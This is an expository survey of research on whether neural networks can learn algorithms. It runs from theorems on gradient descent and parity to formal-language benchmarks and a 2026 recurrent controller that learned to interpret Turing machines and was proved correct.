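Kearns and Valiant's limit applies to every algorithm, so it leaves open whether gradient descent is worse than others. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that it need not be if it adjusts the weights after every single example, a form of stochastic gradient descent. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time from random examples, then a network of polynomial size trained this way can learn it with almost the same accuracy, even with limited precision and some noise in the updates.

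However, Abbe and Sandon design the starting network's connections and weights, rather than choosing them at random, so that the updates emulate the other learning algorithm. The design does not depend on the function to be learned, but it requires an algorithm that can learn the task. Their theorem is a counterpart of Siegelmann and Sontag's for learning, with a learning algorithm in place of the program. It implies that proving a general weakness of deep learning requires further assumptions, for example about the starting weights.

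One such assumption concerns how many examples each update uses. Suppose the label is the parity of a hidden subset of 100 bits, such as bits 3, 41 and 77. Each example gives one equation in binary arithmetic, and solving slightly more than 100 equations usually reveals the subset. So stochastic gradient descent can learn this class too, given the right starting network. But gradient descent that averages over very large batches cannot learn it if there is also modest noise.

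The reason is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so one of them is no help in predicting the other. Whatever function the network computes at the moment, it has almost no correlation with nearly all of the 2^100 candidates. The average gradient is therefore almost the same for all of them, and noise hides the tiny difference. Abbe and Sandon's bound is

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

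m is the number of examples per update, and σ is the strength of the noise. J measures how far the network would move in total if it trained on random labels. C is the average squared correlation between two functions from the class. For hidden subsets of 100 bits, C is 2^−100, or about 10^−30. If J/σ is polynomial and m is large enough, the accuracy is barely better than a coin toss, but the bound rules out nothing when m = 1.

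For parities of hidden subsets of k bits, C is roughly 1 divided by the number of such subsets. Noisy gradient descent on large batches can learn these parities efficiently only if k stays constant as the strings get longer. These limits hold for every starting network. Van Rossem and Saxe's experiments instead used the parity of all the bits as the target, which is a single function rather than an unknown member of a very large class.

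### How many examples a Turing machine needs

Lack of information rarely makes these problems hard. A machine with ten states and three symbols has 90^30 possible tables, so specifying one takes only about 195 bits. If all the machines run within a known time limit, a standard counting argument shows that about 14,000 random examples are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that every table consistent with them predicts at least 99% of new outputs correctly.

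The same is not automatically true of neural networks, since the digits of a few weights can hold far more than 195 bits, and a network might use them to memorize the examples. In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (2021), Colin Wei, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma therefore require both that suitable weights exist and that fitting enough examples guarantees good predictions on new ones. They prove that transformers can meet these requirements for Turing machines that run for at most T steps. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of symbols and the logarithm of T, which doubles when T rises from a thousand to a million.

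Their theorem assumes that the learner has found weights that fit the data well. It gives no efficient way to find them, and Blum and Rivest showed that doing so can be hard even for a network of three neurons.

### Showing the steps

Blum and Rivest's problem becomes easy if the training data also includes the correct outputs of the two hidden neurons. Linear programming can then fit each of the three neurons separately, because the inputs and correct outputs of each are known.

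Training a model on chains of thought has a similar effect. Eran Malach showed in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) that very simple models are enough if the data contains the intermediate steps. According to Papazov and Flammarion's summary, a linear model that writes one token at a time can learn, in Valiant's sense, any computable function on binary strings of a fixed length.

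Parity shows how a linear model can do this. Let p be the parity so far and x the next bit. No single threshold neuron can compute the new parity, x XOR p. But a model can first write a token a that is 1 if x + p ≥ 2, and then write the new parity as a second token that is 1 if x + p − 2a ≥ 1. When the training data contains both tokens, a linear model can easily learn each one separately.

Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic proof also does not apply to learners that receive the steps. A worked decryption of 26 would contain the multiplication 26 × 16 × 25 and so reveal the secret exponent 7. An eavesdropper could not produce such examples without the key.

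In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), Nirmit Joshi and colleagues study models that apply the same rule to produce every token. They show that the number of training examples needed can be independent of the length of the chain of thought. They also describe a simple class of rules that can express any computation and that an efficient algorithm can learn when the training examples include the intermediate steps.

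Papazov and Flammarion let the learner see less than this. The learner watches a Turing machine read, write and move along its tape, but does not see the machine's internal states. For every symbol it reads, the machine's control unit produces a symbol to write and a direction to move. The control unit is therefore a finite-state transducer, and learning the machine from its actions amounts to learning this transducer from its inputs and outputs. With such observations, an algorithm can identify every computable function in the limit, exactly and for inputs of all lengths. Gold proved that this is impossible from the function's inputs and outputs alone.

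Learning is still not efficient in every case. Papazov and Flammarion also prove that no learner that sees such machines run only on a restricted set of inputs can identify every one of them from a polynomial amount of observation, even if they all run in linear time. Papazov and colleagues explain that each move determines which symbol the machine reads next, so runs on the valid inputs may never use parts of the transition table. The helpful examples in Gold's 1978 result could include any sequence of symbols, but a learner watching a machine run sees only the sequences that the machine reads.

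The learner in the positive theorem again works by enumeration and takes exponential time. Gradient descent can still succeed on particular machines, as it did on the universal interpreter that Papazov and colleagues trained in 2026. In all these results, someone who can already carry out the procedure has to supply the steps.

### Small weights and short programs

A learner without such a teacher has to choose among many programs that fit its data. An old proposal is to choose the shortest one. The length of the shortest program that computes a function f is called the Kolmogorov complexity of f, or K(f). Recent work connects K(f) to the size of a network's weights, which engineers often keep small with weight decay.

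Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same block repeatedly to a growing text, with weights rounded to a fixed precision. If every nonzero weight has the smallest size that the rounding allows, the total size of the weights is simply a count of the nonzero ones. Musat proves that the smallest possible total for a network computing f is approximately

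K(f) / log₂ K(f)

in these units, and that the approximation becomes exact in the limit of very complex functions. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need about 50,000 nonzero weights.

The logarithm appears because most of the information is in the positions of the nonzero weights. A rounded weight's value takes only a fixed number of bits, but its position in a large table of mostly zeros takes about log₂ K(f) bits. Listing the positions and values turns any network into a program of roughly the corresponding length. Conversely, Musat stores the shortest program in the pattern of nonzero weights and adds a universal machine to run it.

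This is one reason small weights might help networks generalize. There are few short programs, so one that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by chance. Musat bounds the error of any network that fits all its training examples and halts on every input. The bound is roughly the length of the network's description divided by the number of examples.

The result concerns only the best possible weights, not the course of training, so it does not provide an efficient learner. No algorithm can find the smallest network for every function, because it could be used to approximate the length of the shortest program, which is not computable. Choosing weights at random does not help either. Musat shows that if all weights of ever larger networks come independently from the same distribution, then either almost none of the networks have small weights, or almost none ever produce any output.

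In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) come closer to a usable training method. They score a transformer by the number of bits needed to describe its weights plus the number needed to correct its predictions. They prove that for suitable ways of describing the weights, the best score approaches that of the best possible program, up to a constant, as the network grows. They also construct a version of the score that can be used with gradient descent.

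In a test on an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a simple, hand-built network that generalized well, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find such a solution.

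## What networks learn when trained on formal languages

Shaw and colleagues' optimizers missed a network that scored better on the training objective than the ones they found. Formal languages are good for measuring how often this happens, because a researcher can often write down weights that work, and a short program can check a trained network's answers on strings of any length.

### The 2022 reference experiment

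In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts languages by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages are the lowest of the three levels. Languages at the next level need a stack, and those at the third need a tape about as long as the input. In each task the model must produce an output, such as the parity of a string or the sum of two binary numbers.

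Delétang and colleagues trained the networks on random strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. A network's score is the percentage of output symbols it gets right, averaged over the test lengths, and a score of at least 90% counted as success. Because they used the best score from ten random starts, they measured whether training can find a suitable network, not whether it usually does.

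Two of the recurrent networks had an external memory, one a stack and the other a tape. They act on this memory with weighted blends of actions, such as 90% push and 10% pop for the stack, which gradient descent can adjust gradually. The table gives scores for nine of the tasks. Guessing scores 20% on the ring, arithmetic and sorting tasks and 50% on the others.

| Task | Memory needed | Simple recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
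|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Finite | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Are the first and last symbols equal? | Finite | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Final position after moves on a ring of five places | Finite | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic with brackets, modulo 5 | Stack | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
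| Write a string twice | Tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Add binary numbers | Tape | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Tape | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sort symbols of five kinds | Tape | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

The recurrent networks mostly follow the Chomsky hierarchy. LSTMs can sort because sorting five kinds of symbol only takes counting, which they do well. No network learned to multiply, probably because multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, and these networks take a fixed number per symbol. The tape network's designers also gave it an action that jumps by exactly the length of the input, which helps it write a string twice.

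Some of the successful networks had visibly learned the expected procedure. On string reversal, the stack network pushed symbols until the input ended and then popped them. On parity, the simple recurrent network's activations formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current result and the last symbol. These clusters correspond to the states of a finite automaton with two more states than necessary.

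Transformers failed on three of the four regular tasks with each of five position encodings. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the encodings caused the failures, because longer inputs contain position values that never occurred in training. On string reversal, the first-layer activations for 50-symbol strings resembled those for 40-symbol strings, but those for 150-symbol strings looked completely different.

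Delétang and colleagues caution that suitable weights may exist even when training fails to find them, and that a network that succeeds on strings of 500 symbols may still fail on longer ones.

### What later benchmarks confirmed and changed

Formal language theory classifies machines that accept or reject strings rather than produce output, so Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, trained networks to do the same for 18 languages. Training strings had up to 40 symbols and test strings up to 500. Random strings are often too easy to reject, so the researchers made many of the negative examples by editing a few symbols of a valid string.

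They confirmed the result on parity. The best simple recurrent network and the best LSTM classified every test string correctly, while the best transformer reached 60%. These are the best of 40 models, selected using validation strings of up to 80 symbols. Not every run of the recurrent networks succeeded. When the validation strings were no longer than the training strings, accuracy over ten runs averaged 71% for simple recurrent networks and 90% for LSTMs.

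Other results changed. The transformers now did best at comparing the first and last symbols, averaging 99%, against 83% for LSTMs and 60% for simple recurrent networks. On the ring task, no network scored above 93%, because all of them did poorly on strings that stated the wrong final position.

High scores on these tests can also be misleading. The recurrent networks scored 92% on binary addition, far above the near-guessing scores of 2022, but their only errors were accepting correctly formatted strings with wrong sums. This suggests that they had mostly learned to check the format. None of the three architectures was perfect on any language above the regular level except majority, the set of strings with more 1s than 0s.

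Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) used the original lengths again in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, on 21 regular tasks. On parity, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs scored 100% in all three runs, and transformers scored 49.9%. On the ring task, the LSTMs averaged 60.3%, compared with 100% in 2022. The 2022 score was the best of ten runs, which is naturally higher than an average of three, but the three LSTMs scored so similarly that luck is probably not the whole explanation. Details of the training setup seem to matter, so a single benchmark score is weak evidence about an architecture.

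Pert and colleagues' own design applies one learned operation to neighbouring symbols, then to neighbouring results, until a single result remains. It was perfect on 18 of the 21 tasks. *StackTrans* (2025) gives transformers the kind of memory that helped recurrent networks in 2022 by placing stacks between their layers.

### Seven theories of what transformers find hard

The theorems about single-pass transformers make different assumptions about attention and precision, so they differ on which tasks are hard. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories on 19 tasks. Three of the theories equate the easy tasks with known classes of languages or circuits, such as TC⁰, although TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what transformers can compute. One describes transformers as programs that count symbols, and two describe limits on how much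 information can pass between positions. The seventh, Sensitivity, is the only one about learning. Where a theory had no result for a task, Altabaa and colleagues usually proved one.

They then ran three experiments. In the first, they trained and tested small four-layer transformers on inputs of the same size, from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 training examples. In the second, they trained transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. The third used pretrained language models. A model solved a task if its score closed at least 90% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, and a task counted as easy only if some model solved it at the largest size.

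Adding up the entries in their comparison gives the following totals for all seven theories:

| Experiment | Correct predictions of "hard" | Correct predictions of "easy" | Tasks that proved hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers, same size as in training | 34 of 40 | 47 of 83 | 11 of 19 |
| Small transformers, larger inputs | 27 of 34 | 33 of 68 | 10 of 16 |
| Language models without reasoning | 38 of 40 | 11 of 69 | 15 of 17 |

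Predictions of "hard" held up much better, partly because most tasks proved hard. For the language models, calling every task hard would have been right on 15 of 17 tasks, while the best theory was right on 12. In the first experiment, the counting theory did better than calling everything hard, getting 16 of 19 tasks right instead of 11.

"Easy" is unsurprisingly the weaker prediction, because it doesn't imply that training will find suitable weights. In some theories it means that somebody has constructed such weights, and in others only that nobody has ruled them out.

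Transformers also learned some tasks that the theories classify as hard. Three theories assume that attention picks out individual positions, so they classify majority as hard because it requires an average over the whole input. Real transformers learned majority and remained correct up to 256 bits. The counting theory allows for averaging but not lookup, so it classifies as hard the task of finding the previous occurrence of the last symbol and reporting what came next. Small transformers learned this task at every size, and 5 of the 27 combinations generalized from inputs of at most 32 symbols to inputs of 256.

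### When training cannot fit the data

On parity, Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed even on short strings. With 8-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, their accuracy on the training data itself was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs. There are only 256 different 8-bit strings, so the network saw each one about 2,000 times.

The model can express a solution here, but gradient descent did not find it. If the last position attends equally to all eight bits, it obtains the fraction of 1s, which has nine possible values. The feedforward network then only has to give each value the right label.

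Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin's sensitivity theory offers an explanation for why transformers have trouble learning parity. A function's average sensitivity is the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually. For strings of 100 bits, it is 100 for parity, about 8 for majority, and at most 3 for any function of three fixed bits. Hahn and Rofin showed that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, small changes to its weights change its output a great deal. The weights that compute such a function are therefore isolated points that gradient descent is unlikely to find. Several other theories also predicted that parity would be hard, but they attribute the difficulty to limits on what transformers can express, which is not the cause on 8-bit strings.

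These training runs lasted only 2,048 updates each. Longer training might be enough to fit 8-bit strings, but the transformers that Pert and colleagues trained for at least 100,000 updates still did no better than chance on long strings.

Small transformers failed similarly on a graph task when the training data contained only the final answers. In this task, the transformer reads a list of connections between nodes and must say whether a particular connection is in the list. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and added a label after every connection, saying whether it was the right one. The transformers now solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. Because the question also moved, the labels may not explain all of the improvement, but the result fits the theorems in which intermediate steps make learning easier.

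### When the wrong rule fits the data

A network can also fit its training data perfectly and still fail on longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers learned to track brackets nested at most four deep at every size they trained on, up to 256 pairs. None of the 27 combinations generalized from 32 pairs to 256. Several rules fit the training examples, and the transformers learned one that works only at the lengths they trained on.

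The position encoding influences which rule a transformer learns, and no encoding was best on every task. For brackets of one type with no depth limit, only a network without position encoding succeeded, in one run out of five. The training data also matters. Pert and colleagues' design made mistakes on some bracket tasks, which they trace to combinations of symbols missing from the short training strings. With longer training strings, the design's accuracy rose to at least 99.9%.

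Even the training objective can favour the wrong network. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM by hand that handles strings of *n* *a*s followed by *n* *b*s for every *n*. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings with *n* up to 21. The best trained network was correct up to *n* = 72, but from *n* = 73 it accepted strings with one *b* too few.

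The training objective could hardly have prevented this failure on long strings. A random process generated the training strings, continuing with probability 0.7 after each *a*, so a string with *n* of 73 or more appears about once in 200 billion samples. The trained network's prediction error on the training data was 0.358, the same as the perfect network's. Another network, trained without any precaution against overfitting, had a slightly lower error of 0.357 but did worse on long strings.

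Penalizing large weights, the usual remedy for overfitting, makes the problem worse here because the perfect network uses weights of 127 and more to keep its gates fully open or closed. With a mild penalty on squared weights, the lowest loss near the perfect network was 37,200, compared with 42 near the trained one.

Lan and colleagues propose to penalize information instead of size. Their objective, minimum description length, counts the bits in both the network and its errors, as Shaw and colleagues' score does. It encodes weights as fractions, so 1/10 takes few bits, while the smaller number 0.02234 takes more because it equals 1,117/50,000. The perfect network scores 3,920 and the trained one 5,880, where lower is better.

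In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared training objectives on six formal languages. They started from perfect or near-perfect networks and continued the search with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the networks that score best. For the language of balanced brackets of one type, the description-length objective left the network within 0.1% of the best possible test score. With penalties on weight size, or no penalty, the networks ended up 7.5% to 15.1% worse than the best possible score.

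Much of this damage came from letting the algorithm add units and connections. When it could change only the weights, the gap on brackets shrank to 1.1–1.3%, and the objectives hardly differed on strings of *a*s and *b*s. Gradient descent with the standard objectives also moved away from perfect networks on the three tasks where Abudy and colleagues could test it.

Gradient descent cannot use the new objective directly, because the number of bits needed to write a weight as a fraction jumps when the weight changes slightly. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) instead used a genetic algorithm, which learned several counting languages from scratch. The paper also proved some of the resulting networks correct for inputs of every length. But the same search failed to find a network for brackets of two types, which require a stack.

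### When small errors add up

The best trained network in Lan, Chemla and Katzir's experiment had learned to count, but its stored count gradually decayed, as in Weiss and colleagues' LSTMs. The gate that preserves the stored value is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum. If the sum is 5, the gate is about 0.993, and after 100 steps only half of the stored value is left. If the sum is 127, the gate differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁵⁵, so a computer rounds it to exactly 1. Both gate values work almost equally well on short strings, so training does little to move the network from the first to the second.

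Drift differs from learning a wrong rule because the network has the right procedure but executes it inexactly. Unlike the errors from a wrong rule, drift sets in gradually and at a length one can estimate. It affects finite automata less, since a network can restore their few states at every step. This is probably why van Rossem and Saxe's parity network kept working on very long strings. A count drifts unless the network restores it to a whole number. Delétang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall slightly with length on some tasks they counted as solved, and suggest that small errors in the state or memory are the reason.

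### Do small models tell us anything about large ones?

These results come from tiny networks trained from scratch and may not apply to large language models, which are trained on much of the internet. Altabaa and colleagues gave the same kinds of task to five pretrained models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples. With reasoning turned off, the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

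The objection is half right. A small model's score on a task is a poor guide to a large model's score on it. The large models solved the graph task that small transformers could not learn from final answers alone. But at size 128 none of them solved majority, or the task of reporting the symbol at a given position, and small transformers learned both. Altabaa and colleagues suggest tokenization, training data and training on many tasks at once as possible reasons.

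Single-pass computation remained difficult even for large pretrained models. At 128 bits, none of the five models solved parity, and the only task they solved was checking whether every bit is 1.

Writing out intermediate steps made a much larger difference. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks. The bracket failures may be due to the unusual answer format, in which the model must list every symbol that could legally come next at each point. On addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens in 3% to 25% of cases, depending on the format, but it would still not have solved the task if those cases were excluded. The newest of the five models dates from March 2026, so these failures do not show the limit of what current models can do.

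## A universal interpreter learned from examples in 2026

Networks learn a procedure more easily from its steps than from its answers, and an external memory lets them handle long inputs with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Papazov and colleagues used both ideas to train a recurrent network with only 4,335 adjustable numbers. They extracted a finite automaton from the network and proved that it can run any program written on the grid around it. Researchers had been training networks with similar memories since 2014.

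### Earlier networks with a memory to write on

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) attached a neural controller to a memory of 128 locations. Gradient descent needs smooth changes, so the controller spreads its attention over all the locations instead of reading only one. To move to the next location, it shifts the whole spread. If each shift puts 80% on the right location and 10% on each neighbour, the focus blurs, and after many shifts the controller could no longer pick out one location. The design therefore raises the attention weights to a power and rescales them to sum to 1. For example, cubing weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rescaling them puts 99.6% of the focus on the middle location.

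After training on sequences of up to 20 vectors, the network copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. At length 120 it wrote one vector twice, which put everything after it out of place. Beyond 128 the memory wrapped around and overwrote itself. In another task, the network learned to repeat a sequence up to ten times. It could continue past ten but lost count, and it marked the end after every repetition from the twelfth on.

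*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a network whose memory grows with the input. It applies the same local update to every memory cell, as many times as the input has symbols. Trained only on inputs and answers for numbers of up to 20 bits, it learned binary multiplication and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. Each result came from a search over 729 training runs, of which usually only a few worked at that length.

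Those tests used random numbers, which rarely contain long carries. The chance that a carry runs for k places falls like 2^−k, so random tests don't reveal whether a network can carry over more than about 20 places. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that networks with over 99% accuracy on long random sums often failed on long carries. A network that multiplied 100-digit decimal numbers almost perfectly could get 2 × 2 right but fail when both 2s had many leading zeros. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, made training much more reliable, and all their trained models had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. But a low error rate doesn't show that a network has learned the exact procedure.

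Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, supplied much more information by training on examples that list every step of a procedure and name the subprogram each step calls. To add two numbers, for example, the main program calls a routine for one column, which calls a routine for the carry. A single network learned 21 such programs. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, had the programs call themselves. Each call starts with a fresh recurrent state, so there are only finitely many situations to check. According to Papazov and colleagues, this network learned addition from 200 examples with at most three digits, worked on 5,000 digits, and was proved correct for every length. However, the training examples had already divided the procedure into named parts.

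In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) gave the learner far less help. Their controller moves by whole cells along discrete tapes, which makes it Turing complete in principle. Discrete moves have no gradient, so the controller learned them by reinforcement learning, which makes a move more likely if it led to correct output. A standard LSTM controller learned to copy a sequence but not to reverse one. Reversal required a special controller with a built-in route for copying symbols, and training had to start with short sequences. Adding long numbers remained too hard.

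### A controller on a grid

Papazov and colleagues again use discrete memory, but they train the controller with demonstrations instead of rewards. The controller works on a two-dimensional grid without edges. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stops. The unlimited memory is entirely outside the network, as with the tape that McCulloch and Pitts suggested in 1943.

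The controller stores a list h of d activations and has three matrices for each symbol x that it can read:

new h = A[x] × h

scores for writing = B[x] × h

scores for moving = C[x] × h

It writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores. The update has no threshold or other activation function, but it can simulate any finite automaton. State i becomes a list with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere, and A[x] moves the 1 to the position of the next state. For parity, A[0] leaves the list unchanged and A[1] swaps its two entries. All the weights are 0 or 1, so there are no rounding errors.

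Each update is linear in h, so a computer can combine the updates in pairs during training, as it does for the fast recurrent layers described earlier. This works only because the demonstration fixes in advance which symbols the controller reads. When the controller runs on its own, each symbol it reads depends on its previous move, so the computer has to calculate the updates one at a time.

### What the learner sees and what it doesn't

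A program written by hand, called the expert, carries out the task. The training data consists of traces like those in Papazov and Flammarion's theorem. They record each move the expert makes and each symbol it reads or writes, but not its internal state. Papazov and colleagues compare this to watching a teacher at a blackboard and seeing the chalk but not the teacher's thoughts.

The expert for binary addition has 11 states. It takes the last digit of the second number, carries it left along the row below, adds it to the matching digit of the first number, and returns for the next digit. Following its rules for 1 + 1 gives a run of 26 steps, and in several of them it reads a 1 but acts differently:

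| Step | Reads | Writes | Moves | What the expert is doing (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | looking for the plus sign |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | down | going to mark the current column |
| 9 | 1 | blank | down | picking up a digit of the second number |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | left | adding 1 to 1 and carrying |
| 26 | 1 | 1 | stop | finished |

To predict these actions, the learner has to develop its own internal states that distinguish the five situations. The training objective compares only the predicted writes and moves with the expert's.

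### From three digits to 5,000

Papazov and colleagues trained controllers on four arithmetic tasks. To pass at a given length, a controller had to match every action of the expert on ten random pairs of numbers of that length and on every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 999…9 + 111…1. They included the repeated-digit pairs because the Neural GPU had failed on inputs of this kind. The last column shows how many training schedules led to success at the maximum test length.

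| Task | Adjustable numbers | Traces | Longest numbers in training | Maximum test length | Successful schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

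Adding two numbers made of 5,000 nines takes the expert 50,070,010 steps, and the successful controllers got every step right. The Neural GPU needed about 200,000 examples for binary addition. By the same strict test, it managed at most 20 digits in addition and 8 in multiplication. The comparison favours the new controllers because they learned from traces, which contain much more information than the answers used to train the Neural GPU.

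Success also depended on the training schedule. All nine schedules for binary addition produced controllers that passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four of them failed on repeated digits. More training did not always help. One controller passed the full test at 2,630 digits after 200,000 updates, at only 1,062 after 300,000, and at 5,000 after 400,000.

The linear design is not essential, since a simple recurrent network and a GRU also reached the maximum lengths in both binary tasks from the same number of traces. These were single selected runs with different settings, so they don't show which design learns best. In the experiments of Weiss and colleagues, a GRU had failed to count even to 39, but here a GRU could keep the count on the grid.

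### Learning to run programs

For the universal task, the grid contains a Turing machine's transition table, with the machine's input in the row below. Each row of the table holds one rule. Suppose the machine is in state 0 and reads a 1, and that it should then write 0, move right and enter state 2. With three states, the row for this rule is

1, blank, L, 0, S, 0, 0, R

The letters L, R and S stand for the digits 0, 1 and 2 when they encode a state, so L is state 0 and S is state 2. The 0s on either side of the S are separators, and the last two symbols give the symbol to write and the move.

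The expert interpreter has 15 states and three movable bookmarks it can jump to. To simulate one step, it bookmarks its place on the machine's tape and jumps to the rules for the machine's current state, where it finds the row for the symbol it has read. It goes through the code of the next state digit by digit, moving another bookmark to the rules for that state. Finally, it reads what to write and where to move, then jumps back to the tape to write the symbol and make the move.

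The training data consisted of 75 traces of this expert running five programs on inputs of at most five symbols. One program computes parity, two shift a string by one cell, and two are artificial machines whose number of states can vary. The trained controller matched the expert on inputs of 500 symbols for all five programs and for five others not in the training data, including ones that reverse or copy a string. The longest run took 15,316,822 steps. The two artificial machines were also tested with more states, in one case 2,001.

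The weights stayed the same, and only the table on the grid changed. All three controllers trained for 500,000 updates passed all ten tests. Other training settings were less successful, and controllers trained for half as long failed one or two tests.

### Wrong controllers that fit every example

Papazov and colleagues also constructed controllers that match the expert on all the training data but fail on longer inputs. The one for addition has 14 states, three more than the expert. It uses the extra states to count the digits of the first number and stops when it reaches a fourth. The training range covers 14 binary strings of one to three digits, and therefore 196 possible sums. The controller performs all of them exactly as the expert does, so even a complete set of training traces could not distinguish the two. A similar controller for multiplication stops at the sixth digit.

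In principle, training could have produced such controllers. Papazov and colleagues also trained a softmax version, in which every column of the matrices is a list of probabilities. Some of these networks were two or three times as large as the expert, which was large enough to represent the wrong rule, yet five of six reached the maximum length in each binary task. Gradient descent seems to be biased towards rules that keep working on longer inputs, but nobody has explained why.

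Longer tests would reveal the difference between these two controllers, but no general method can calculate how long a test must be. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for any two controllers, a length L such that if they agree on all inputs up to length L, they agree on all inputs. Take any program, and build two controllers that, on an input of n symbols, simulate the program for n steps. They end with different actions if the program halts within those n steps, and with the same action otherwise. These controllers agree on every input exactly when the program never halts. Calculating L and comparing the controllers on the finitely many inputs up to that length would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

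The argument rules out a method that works for all pairs of controllers, but one can still prove that a particular pair agrees by examining how the controllers work.

### Extracting a machine and proving it correct

With 15 activations of 32 bits each, a trained controller is a finite automaton with up to 2^480 states, far too many to examine. Papazov and colleagues therefore reduce it to a small machine in one of two ways.

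For the linear controllers, the method runs the network on sample inputs and records the list h at every step. It groups lists that lie close together, and each group becomes a state. If the same state and symbol lead to several groups, those groups merge. If a group contains lists that call for different actions, the method starts again with half the distance. It never uses the expert's own states. For the universal controller, 100 short runs gave 49 states, and merging states with identical behaviour left 44, compared with the expert's 15.

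For the softmax version, training continues with a penalty on uncertainty. The penalty for each column is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.5 for two equal probabilities and 0 when one of them is 1. As the weight of the penalty increases, every column approaches a single 1 with 0s elsewhere. Replacing the largest entry in each column with 1 and the others with 0 then gives a discrete machine directly. This turned the universal controller into a machine with 28 states.

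The proof pairs each stage of the expert's work with the states that the extracted machine can be in at that stage. Suppose the expert and the machine start in a matching pair, with the same grid and position. The proof must show that, for every symbol they could read there, both write the same symbol, make the same move and end in another matching pair. Then their grids remain identical, and by induction they agree for as long as they run. For the 44-state machine, this requires 160 checks.

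The difficult part of the proof is showing which symbols can occur at each stage. Excluding the halting state, the 44-state machine has 387 combinations of state and symbol, but it has rules for only 73 of them because the others never came up in the sample runs. The proof has to show that they never come up in any valid run. One lemma, for instance, shows that a search down the table for the next state's rules cannot pass from code digit 0 to code digit 2 without meeting a 1, because the program numbers its states without gaps.

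OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs. Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, and a program performs the individual checks. The proofs show that both extracted machines correctly simulate every Turing machine with a binary alphabet on every nonempty binary input. The 28-state machine also handles empty input, but the 44-state machine fails on it because it has no rule for starting on a blank cell. There are eight such proofs, covering all five tasks.

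### From the machine back to the network

The theorem concerns the extracted machines. Applying it to the trained networks takes a further assumption, which depends on the method of extraction.

The grouping method relies on the assumption that no further run of the network, however long, would change the extracted machine. In the universal task, the machine stopped changing at the 23rd of 100 runs. In decimal multiplication, it was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000 runs, so the evidence there is weaker. A finite number of runs without a change cannot prove the assumption for either task.

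In the softmax version, the activations must always stay close to a single 1 among 0s. Suppose that with perfect activations the right action scores at least 0.9 higher than any other action. If the activations are off by at most 0.3 in total and rounding changes each score by at most 0.01, the right action still scores at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.58 higher, so the network selects it.

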